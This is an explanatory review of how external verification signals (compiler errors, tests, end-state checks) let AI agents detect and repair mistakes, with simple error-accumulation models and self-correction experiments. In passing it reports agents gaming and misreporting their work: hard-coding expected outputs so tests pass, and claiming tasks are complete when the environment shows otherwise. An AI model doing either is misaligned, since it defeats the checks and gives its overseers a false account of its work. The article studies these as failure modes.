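# How external verification signals let AI agents recover from errors

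## What an external signal is and how recovery proceeds

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It acts through a tool (a shell command, a file edit, a mouse click), reads the result, and chooses the next action. Agents now write software, operate desktop programs and browse the web this way, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and they make mistakes throughout. Many of these mistakes do little harm because something outside the model reveals them. For example, a compiler rejects a line, a test fails, or a folder doesn't contain the file the agent was supposed to save there. Such information is called an external verification signal, and any procedure that produces it is a check. Much other work has fewer checks than programming, so it matters how much of an agent's reliability comes from the model and how much from the checks.

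*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the cycle of acting and observing the form that most agents still follow. At step $t$, the agent picks its next action $a_t$ based on its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct also lets the model write free text between actions. Yao and colleagues call this text a thought and point out that it does not affect the environment, so it brings back no observation. The agent can still find a bug by thinking, but only from information already in its context.

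The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions and returns the results. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, isolated workspaces, memory, permission limits and feedback channels among the harness's parts. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations on one task.

An error is a wrong step, which the agent may still correct, whereas a failure is a wrong final outcome. An agent that writes a broken function, runs it, sees it crash and fixes it has made an error without failing. A silent error is one that produces no signal when it occurs.

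### Six steps from an error to a repaired result

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example trajectory that shows most of the process. The task was to write a shell script for a web service that needs a PostgreSQL database. The script had to try to connect to the database every second, using the address in the DATABASE_URL setting. Once the database responded, the script had to print a success message and run whatever command the user supplied.

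1. An error occurs. The agent wrote its own small parser to split the address into host, port and database name, and the parser split it wrongly. Saving a file with a faulty parser in it triggers nothing, so at this point the error was silent.
2. A check exposes the error. Before finishing, the agent tried an address that included an explicit port. The database client answered that the database "db:5432" does not exist.
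3. The agent finds the cause. The message gave only a symptom. But "db:5432" is a host and a port, so the parser must have put both into the field for the database name.
4. The agent changes the work. It gave up parsing the address by hand.
5. The agent undoes side effects. Here it had none to undo, since a failed connection leaves the database as it was. A clumsier reaction to the same message would have been to create a database called "db:5432", and then someone would have had to remove it. Returning the environment to an earlier state before trying again is a rollback.
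6. The agent rechecks, then stops. It ran a syntax check and exercised both paths through the script: the waiting message repeated while the database was unavailable, and the test command ran once it was up. Only then did the agent report the task complete.

The second step matters because if the agent had tried only an address without a port, the script might well have worked and been released with the bug still in it.

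Undoing side effects is easy to overlook in programming, where version control means it takes almost no effort, but it matters more elsewhere. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a flawed action changes the environment and may be hard to reverse, unlike a flawed chat reply, which a user can ignore. Its method therefore treats each proposed change as a conjecture and carries it out only after trying to refute it.

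The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Fu and colleagues argue that this rule should depend on verification rather than the model's confidence, so that the loop ends when the required checks pass, when more attempts no longer improve the state, or when a person has to review the work. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe the same decision statistically. The true state of the solution is hidden, each check gives noisy evidence about it, and the system has to choose whether to commit, verify further, try another branch, roll back or abstain. They offer this as a way to analyse agents and do not assume that current models compute it.

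In a pilot reported in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), an agent with no component able to reject its output answered none of ten research questions, and every run ended at a step cap or a token limit. With verifiers in place, the agent answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot covers 47 runs with one small model, so it offers only a hint about stopping behaviour.

### What makes a signal external

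An external signal has to depend on the state of the work, not only on the model's opinion of it. One way to check this is to imagine replacing the work with a subtly broken copy while leaving the model's conclusions about it unchanged. The output of a compiler or a test can change, but a statement like "I implemented this correctly" cannot, because the model generates it from its record of having done the work. A model that revises an answer based only on such statements is self-correcting without feedback.

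Afoud and Wu define external signals somewhat differently. Their externality condition requires the verdict to come from a component distinct from the one that produced the work, and their authority condition requires the surrounding program to enforce the verdict. Most coding agents do not meet the second condition, because they receive outside information but can ignore it. The first condition concerns only the source of the verdict, so it admits some verdicts that are only opinions. Three kinds of check are borderline cases.

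A test that the agent wrote is only partly external. Running it shows what the code does, but the model supplies the expected answer, so if the agent misread the request, the same mistake can go into both the code and the test. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, graded ten coding agents with hidden tests, which the agents never see, and found that the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting wrong work as finished. Passing a self-written test is good evidence that the code runs and does what the agent intended, but much weaker evidence that the agent understood the request.

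A second model acting as reviewer is outside the first model's judgement, but if it only reads the work, it adds just one more opinion. Cuadron and Gupta had each of ten models judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, the strict reviewers rejected 41–58% of the correct ones, and overall the verdicts were right 53% of the time. This result applies to reviewers with the information provided in the experiment. A reviewer that can run the code and observe the result is in a better position, but much of the useful information then comes from the run.

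A screenshot is external evidence, but the model still has to interpret it. After a failed save, the screen will generally look different than after a successful one, whatever the model has concluded. The model can still miss the difference if it overlooks a greyed-out button or mistakes a warning for a confirmation. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens and robots, lists application state and failed tool calls as further evidence of progress, and notes that self-generated critique alone need not match the actual environment. Where an agent can query the application or look for the file on disk, it can compare the result with what it expected instead of interpreting an image.

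An action can run to completion without achieving its purpose. If the agent then reports the task done when the environment shows otherwise, it has produced a false success. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs, with and without a check of the end state. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the paper's pooled utility scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). It did not help a GPT model, because that model's final reports were already cautious enough to avoid those claims.

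### Wrong verdicts and cheap checks

An external signal can be wrong. Software testers have long distinguished two kinds of mistake, and Cem Kaner illustrates both in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. The first is a false pass, in which the check approves wrong work. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 passes a test of its output even if it took ten hours, which means that something is badly wrong with it. The second is a false alarm, in which the check rejects correct work. A test that requires a network printer to print a page within a minute may report a fault when another computer's long document was ahead in the queue.

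| | Check reports an error | Check reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| Work is wrong | Detected error | False pass |
| Work is correct | False alarm | Correct pass |

Two rates follow from this table. The detection rate is the share of wrong work that a check exposes, or Pr(check reports an error | work is wrong). The repair rate is the share of exposed errors that the agent then fixes, or Pr(final result is correct | work was wrong and the check reported it).

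Luo and colleagues estimated the detection and repair rates of ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. To determine whether a solution was correct when the agent began to check it, they found the earliest point in each trajectory at which a complete solution existed, replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official grader on the result. The agents' own checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions on average, and the agents repaired 49.36% of those. The repair rate varied far more between models (from about 24% to 76%) than the detection rate (from about 49% to 72%).

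The detection rate is how often a check reports an error when the work is wrong. It is easily confused with the trustworthiness of a verdict, which is how likely the work is to be wrong given what the check reported. In the same trajectories, 92.65% of error reports were correct, but only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. So an agent should nearly always believe a failure reported by one of its own checks, but a solution that passed on these tasks was about as likely to be wrong as right. The second figure depends on how much of the work was wrong to begin with, and would be higher on easier tasks.

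A check is practical to run many times during a task if it is fast, automatic and accurate enough. Parsers, type checkers and linters (programs that scan code for suspicious patterns) need the least computation because they don't run the program. Running the program takes more, and running a full test suite takes more still. Afoud and Wu use the word "gate" for a check written as ordinary program logic. In their pilot, gates produced eight of the nine observed corrections without any extra model calls. They also note the limits of gates, which give the same verdict every time and pass any error their rules don't express.

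Accuracy belongs in the definition because a false alarm makes the agent try to repair something that works, and a false pass makes it stop looking for an error that is still there. Careful human review may be accurate, but nobody can do it after every edit.

### Where the idea came from

Using a measured result to correct the next action is much older than computing. Control engineers call a system closed loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle, and open loop when something breaks that cycle, according to a textbook chapter hosted by Caltech. A University of Illinois lecture gives a famous example, the centrifugal governor that James Watt patented in 1788 to control the speed of a steam engine. Control systems use sensors to measure the quantity of interest, a controller to process the measurement, and actuators to act on the machine. Fu and colleagues borrow these terms in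 their survey, calling compilers and tests "deterministic sensors" and the harness a "cybernetic governor".

The analogy is limited because an engine's speed is a single number with a known target, and nothing comparable exists for the correctness of a program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. An oracle is whatever makes that distinction, and if nobody has automated it, a person has to judge.

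Kaner traces the pessimistic view of oracles to Elaine Weyuker, who argued in 1980 that a complete oracle is rarely attainable and that testers use partial ones instead. For example, a tester who does not know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still reject an answer of 7,000,000. In 1998 Doug Hoffman added that no one can fully specify the state in which a program should leave a machine, because that state includes memory, disk and attached devices. If Hoffman is right, when a tester's or an agent's check passes, it means only that the check found none of the faults it looks for.

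In 2023, three papers connected signals of this kind to language models. The papers are now dated, since the strongest model in any of them was GPT-4 and the tasks were mostly short functions, quiz questions and household text games.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program, explain it, and receive feedback, repeating until the feedback indicated that the program was correct or the turns ran out. Where unit tests supplied the feedback, accuracy rose by up to 12%. On database queries without tests, where the model had to judge correctness from its own explanation and the table the query returned, accuracy rose by 2–3%. Despite its name, the "execution trace" feedback was not external, because the model wrote it by simulating the program line by line without running it.

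*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop beyond code by giving models a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The models used the results to criticise and then correct their answers. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 51.8 to 62.0 with search, but only to 55.2 when the model had to make up the evidence itself. The tool made less difference on grade-school arithmetic word problems, where the score rose from 72.5 to 78.2 with the interpreter and to 77.0 without it.

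In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents wrote up to six tests for each programming problem, ran them, and after a failure stored a written diagnosis for the next attempt. On 50 hard Rust problems, the base model solved 60%. Diagnosis without tests lowered that to 52%, because the model could not tell when its code was already right and made harmful edits. Tests without diagnosis left it at 60%. Combining them raised it to 68%, so this model, at least, needed both to improve.

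Shinn and colleagues also encountered false passes. On the Python benchmark HumanEval, 1.4% of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another benchmark, MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. They preferred false alarms because an agent may notice that a failing test is mistaken, whereas it submits at once after a false pass.

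All three papers had to build the loop around the model with prompts and scripts, whereas current agents mostly start it themselves. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents running in the same harness. In 99.53% of the trajectories where the agents produced a complete solution, they then checked their work.

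## How detection and repair limit accumulated error

Nearly all current agents check their work, so their recovery from errors depends largely on how many errors the checks expose and how many of those the agents then repair. Three simple mathematical models show how these two rates affect the error that accumulates over a long task. The models assume that every step, check and repair succeeds or fails independently of the others. This isn't true of real agents, but the models still show what limits recovery.

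### Recovery within a step

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must end up right. On each step the agent makes an error with probability $e$. A check exposes the error with probability $d$ (the detection rate), and the agent repairs an exposed error with probability $r$ (the repair rate). A step stays wrong only if the agent errs and does not recover, which has probability $e(1-dr)$. The chance of finishing with every step right is therefore

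$$(1 - e(1-dr))^n.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, this gives:

| $d$ | $r$ | Chance that a step stays wrong | Success over 20 steps | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.050 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.035 | 0.49 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.027 | 0.58 | 26 |
| 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.86 | 95 |

Luo and colleagues report 0.61 and 0.49 as averages for whole solutions, so applying them to single steps is only an illustration. Because the detection and repair rates are multiplied, a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. With a detection rate of 0.61, even perfect repair would raise success only to 0.67.

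*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to chemistry questions. Its check compared the models' claims with reference databases and, when a claim was wrong, gave the model the correct value. Without the check, 22% of the molecular formulas were wrong. The check detected 82% of these errors and the models repaired 97% of those, so the predicted remaining error was $0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97)$, or 4.5%. The measured error was 4%.

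The repair rate was between 80% and 97% for every kind of claim studied, but the detection rate ranged from 19% to 94%, so detection determined how much the check helped. One model, Qwen3-235B, got 59% of its formation energies (a property of chemical compounds) wrong. The check caught none of the 57 errors it could have caught, and the model's accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Repeated repair rounds

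An agent whose repair fails can try again. Suppose each new version gets a fresh check, which exposes a remaining error with probability $d$ whatever earlier checks found, and the agent stops at the first pass. Let $R$ be the share of errors that it eventually repairs. With probability $dr$ the first round succeeds. With probability $d(1-r)$ the check exposes the error but the repair fails, which puts the agent back where it began. Otherwise the error passes and the agent stops. So

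$$R = dr + d(1-r)R, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad R = \frac{dr}{1-d+dr}.$$

For $d = 0.61$ and $r = 0.49$, the agent recovers 30% of errors with one round, 39% with two, 42% with three and 43% with no limit. $R$ cannot exceed $d$, and it equals $d$ only when every repair succeeds or every error is detected. If an error passes its first check, the loop ends, so extra rounds cannot fix it. Each failed repair produces another wrong version, which may pass the next check.

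*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that answered questions about medical images and verified their own answers for five rounds. Among the runs that began with a wrong answer, the cumulative false-pass rate, which measures how often models approved wrong answers, was 87.67%. A better check lowered it to 42.72%. The better check helped mainly by not approving errors, and repeated correction added little.

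Fresh checks are a poor description of a test suite, which gives the same verdict on the same error every time. Suppose instead that a fixed share $d$ of errors always fails the tests, the rest always passes, and a failed repair leaves the error as it was. A failed repair then can't slip through, and after $k$ rounds the agent has recovered

$$d\,(1-(1-r)^k).$$

At the same rates, the share of errors repaired is 30% after one round, 45% after two and 53% after three, and it approaches 61%. Repeated repair therefore achieves more with a fixed test than with fresh checks. Rerunning the same test without repairs exposes no further errors, so three runs still expose 61%, whereas three independent checks would expose 94%. In practice, a failed repair may also turn a visible error into one that the test misses, for example when the agent hard-codes the expected output.

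Asking several reviewers doesn't make their verdicts independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models this as a blind spot that all critics share, where adding critics doesn't help. Cai and colleagues give a standard approximation for repeated samples: $K$ samples with average correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to about $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If verdicts behave the same way, ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more at the same correlation can't raise that above two.

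An agent might abandon the repair and start over, but false passes limit this approach too. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and the check accepts every correct attempt and 39% of the wrong ones. Iyengar's formula then gives the chance that an accepted attempt is correct as $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.39)$, or 72%, however many attempts the agent makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds that extra attempts can even lower the expected payoff when false passes carry a penalty, because easy tasks succeed within a few attempts and the hard ones that remain are more likely to produce a false pass.

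### Recovery later in the task

The within-step model treats an error as permanent if the agent misses it at the time. But a programmer often discovers a bug much later, when something that depends on it breaks, and an agent can do the same. To allow for this, let the work be either sound or broken after each step. Sound work breaks with probability $e$ per step, and the agent restores broken work with probability $q$ per step. If $s_t$ is the chance that the work is sound after $t$ steps, then

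$$s_{t+1} = (1-e)\,s_t + q\,(1-s_t).$$

This settles where as much work breaks as recovers, so that $es = q(1-s)$ and

$$s = \frac{q}{q+e}.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $q = 0.2$, the chance of being sound falls from 1 to 0.80 within about 20 steps and then stays there. Even with $q$ as low as 0.05, it never falls below 0.50.

The chance that the work has never been broken after $t$ steps is $(1-e)^t$, and later recovery cannot change it. It is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.006 after 100. For a program that nobody uses until it is finished, only the final state matters, so the relevant number is 0.80. When an agent sends payments or deletes files without a backup, an error may do its harm at once, so the relevant number is closer to 0.006.

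In many tasks, a person or the agent can undo an error for a while but not forever. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this with a third state, for work that has failed irreversibly. If broken work becomes irreversible with probability $h$ per step, then an error eventually becomes irreversible with probability $h/(q+h)$. With the paper's illustrative value of $h = 0.05$, faster detection that raises $q$ from 0.05 to 0.45 reduces the share of errors that become irreversible from half to one in ten.

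The levelling-off also requires that every kind of error has some chance of being detected later. If no check the agent ever runs can detect 39% of errors, the chance of having avoided all of these is $(1 - 0.05 \times 0.39)^t$, which is 0.67 after 20 steps and 0.14 after 100. If any share of errors is permanently undetectable, however small, the chance of success falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

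The same mathematics describes a model that repeatedly revises an answer. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same questions again for five rounds without outside feedback. Here $q$ is the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and $e$ is the chance of the reverse. Whatever the starting accuracy, it approached $q/(q+e)$, the level that the formula predicted from a single round. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo, are old by now, but for any model, more rounds lower accuracy if it starts above $q/(q+e)$. At $e = 0.05$ and $q = 0.2$, for example, accuracy would drift down from 90% to 80%.

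### When checking does harm

A check can do the same kind of damage if it raises false alarms. Let $c$ be the chance that the work was already right, $f$ the chance that the check rejects correct work (the false-alarm rate), and $b$ the chance that a needless revision breaks it. One round of checking and revising changes the chance of being right by $(1-c)dr - cfb$. So checking hurts when

$$c f b > (1-c)\,d r.$$

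For example, with $d = 0.61$ and $r = 0.49$ again, $f = 0.10$ and $b = 0.30$, a round of checking raises the share of correct work by about 5 percentage points if 75% was already right. If 95% was already right, the same round lowers it by 1.4 points, because few errors remain to repair and more correct work can be damaged. The break-even point is 91%. A compiler has a false-alarm rate close to zero, so an agent can run it on nearly perfect code with almost no risk.

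Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition in terms of the odds $c/(1-c)$, which rise from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. The share of wrong answers repaired has to exceed the share of right answers spoiled by this factor. In Reitich's experiment, two small models solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading each other's solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Mistral started at 35%, corrected 263 answers, spoiled 10, and reached 85%.

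Reitich also reanalysed an older result in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 grade-school problems and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model could have fixed at most nine, and it must have made between 8 and 17 correct answers wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same identity and notes that it matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

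A high detection rate doesn't by itself reduce errors. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a formation energy whenever the model's repeated answers disagreed. Where the model's answers contained readable values, detection rose from 19% to 94–95%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector also flagged nearly all of the correct values from one model, and because it couldn't provide the right number, only 46% of the flagged values were correct after regeneration. When the models criticised their own formation energies without any tools, they corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 correct answers to wrong ones.

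### Where independence fails

The three models treat $e$, $d$, $r$ and $q$ as constants, but errors cluster in recorded trajectories. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Harder tasks produce more wrong steps throughout, which must account for some of this difference, so the figures overstate how much one error causes the next.

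In the software tasks, the step after a wrong one was correct more often than not. But 69.5% of all runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task. A correct step evidently doesn't repair the damage from the wrong step before it, so $q$ shouldn't be estimated from the step-by-step figures.

One reason errors cluster is that earlier errors left in a model's context make further errors more likely, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect, but hiding older turns helped, at least on a task where the model no longer needed them. Newer models may be less affected, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites related work finding that the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering. The repair rate isn't constant either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites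 figures for an early coding agent running GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

The error rate may also depend on task length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks four times as long if the parts are independent, but it solved 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but correlation alone would raise the chance that all four parts succeed, because successes would cluster too. The gap requires later parts to be harder, or recovery to be worse, than in a short task.

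*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared a 24-step chain of small calculations with a 48-step chain that began with the same 24 steps. The model Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao posed the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. If agents behave similarly, verifying an intermediate result could rule out an existing error and also reduce later ones, because the agent can start afresh from that result.

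### The half-life of an agent

Whether agents recover from their mistakes should also show in how their success declines with task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, rated tasks by the time a human needs for them and estimated the length at which each agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these data reasonably well. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, provided it has not failed already (a constant hazard). If $T$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time, then its success on a task of length $t$ is

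$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

$T$ is thus a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as $T$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about a quarter, with 50% success at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did better than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% success at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length.

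A constant hazard is evidence against later recovery, which would make success rates level off on long tasks, but not against recovery within the same step. The within-step model also has a constant hazard, $e(1-dr)$ per step, so an agent that makes few errors can have the same half-life as one that makes many but repairs most of them immediately.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull survival curve, $S(t) = \exp(-(t/\lambda)^k)$, where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k < 1$ means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord also warned that the data provide little evidence about high reliability, because the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, yet the task length at which an agent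 succeeds 99% of the time is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve.

Zhao replied in November 2026 that no such curve can show a falling hazard within a task. Suppose agents survive each hour with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the other half. Average success is 60% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks, but a single constant hazard across all tasks would give 36% on two-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall even though it is constant on each kind of task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

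Running each task several times helps separate the two explanations, because differences between tasks make repeated runs of the same task agree. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and found a rising one for some of the strongest models. But this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task, which isn't true of Zhao's chain of calculations. Zhao therefore recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance.

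## Experiments that give or withhold an outside verdict

When an agent fixes its code after a failed test, it has received new information, a reason to think again and another attempt. Any of these might explain the recovery, and the repair rate in the formulas above includes repairs from any cause. To separate these causes, researchers use tasks with known answers and vary whether the model is told if its answer was right.

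### Revision with and without the right answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers compared every answer with the correct one and stopped once the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

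| Model and task | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step factual questions | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

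When models reviewed their own answers for two rounds without an outside verdict, accuracy fell in every reported comparison. Llama-2's accuracy dropped further, from 62.0% to 36.5% on the math problems. Rewording the review request did not raise accuracy above its starting level.

The design of the comparison favours the verdict, because the loop stops at a right answer and so can't replace it with a wrong one. The verdict also lets the model rule out wrong answers. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that learned its choice was wrong and then guessed twice among the other four would fix half of its errors. GPT-3.5 fixed 57%, so most of that gain may not have required better reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that the version with the verdict is artificial, since nobody who already has the answer needs the model. Programming is different, because tests can show that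 a program is correct even if nobody had a correct program beforehand.

The researchers also tested whether extra answers would help as much without debate. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other's answers reached 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. In a constrained writing task, an earlier success at self-correction depended on the review prompt, which contained clearer instructions than the original prompt. When the model had full instructions from the start, it scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

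In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied why unaided revision fails. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on artificial tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding the first wrong step, was right 53% of the time. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

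Researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own reasoning and had it start again from that step. It corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5–22%, so knowing the location helped beyond the benefit of a new attempt. Finding the error was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the location.

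### Reasoning models that backtrack unprompted

Models in 2023 mostly wrote short answers. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often abandon a line of thought without being told it is wrong. This looks like the ability Huang and colleagues failed to find.

Models can sometimes recover from errors without an outside verdict. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted an error in models' reasoning, and the models often still reached the right answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured accuracy on problems where the reasoning contained at least one detected failure. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. The two kinds recovered about equally often on a mixed visual mathematics benchmark, and ordinary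 models recovered more often on a logic benchmark that mostly required pattern matching.

Reversals occur even in models that reason in internal vectors rather than text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model settled on an answer and later changed it in 32% of cases. These cases had 34% higher accuracy than the rest, although only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer. This correlation doesn't establish that changing the answer caused the higher accuracy.

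Models correct much less once they have produced an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers when it checked its finished answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), researchers correctly told models that certain answers were wrong, but most models then fixed fewer than 5% of them, presumably because they could not solve the problems.

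Training on examples of correction does not reliably help either. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on sets of solutions, varying the share of problems that showed a wrong answer being corrected from 0% to 100%. The best and worst models differed by only 1.7 percentage points in accuracy, and the gains from training on reflection came mainly from better first answers. *FoE* (2026) found that reasoning models reflect less often and less deeply after their first attempt at a solution. Many of their attempted corrections in later solutions do not fix the error.

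Part of the problem may be that models treat their own text differently from other text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with identical errors, either as their own output or as someone else's. The models often fixed an error in someone else's text but left it alone in their own. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, this blind spot averaged 64.5%, according to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after an error led the models to correct more errors, so they had some ability to correct them but had not used it.

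Olympiad mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) had models write, check and revise proofs without an answer key. Using then publicly available models, the pipeline reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar system, Aletheia, that has moved on to research-level problems. These results show that models can sometimes supply a useful verdict themselves, but the systems use far more computation than a single review, so the results don't show how much one unaided revision helps. Proofs are also an unusually favourable case, because a written proof contains everything needed to judge it.

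The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. A narrower claim has held up better: once a model has settled on an answer, it gains little from reviewing it again without new information. *RefineBench* (2025) supports this on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most models, including reasoning models, improved little over five rounds of unaided revision but improved a lot when told which requirements their answers had missed. Many of the models in these studies are at least a year old, so the narrower claim also needs to be tested on current agents.

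### Feedback compared with another attempt

A model that revises its work after a failed test would sometimes have succeeded on a second try without any feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared giving feedback with simply asking again. Small Qwen coding models had up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. Some retries contained only the original request, some added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, and some added the failed program and its test output.

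The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the tasks when asked again without seeing its failed program. It solved 68.8% when shown the failed program, whether or not it also saw the test output. At 7 billion parameters, results in the three conditions were within two percentage points of each other. Verma attributes the lower score to anchoring. When shown a failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

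In every condition, the retries stopped once a program passed the tests, so the pass or fail verdict determined which attempt to keep. Without it, there would have been no way to choose among eight fresh programs. The experiment found no value in the *content* of the test output for these small models, but it does not refute the value of the verdict as an external signal for recovery.

Other experiments find that the content of the feedback does help. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a similar study of small models, reports that generic diagnostic text could not replace the results of running the code. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repairs guided by error messages did at least as well as independent samples for three of four models and worse for the smallest. The repairs and the independent samples also used different amounts of randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate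 the effect of the error messages. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), feedback from a verifier raised coverage of random grid problems by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts, though restarts closed most of the gap on more structured problems.

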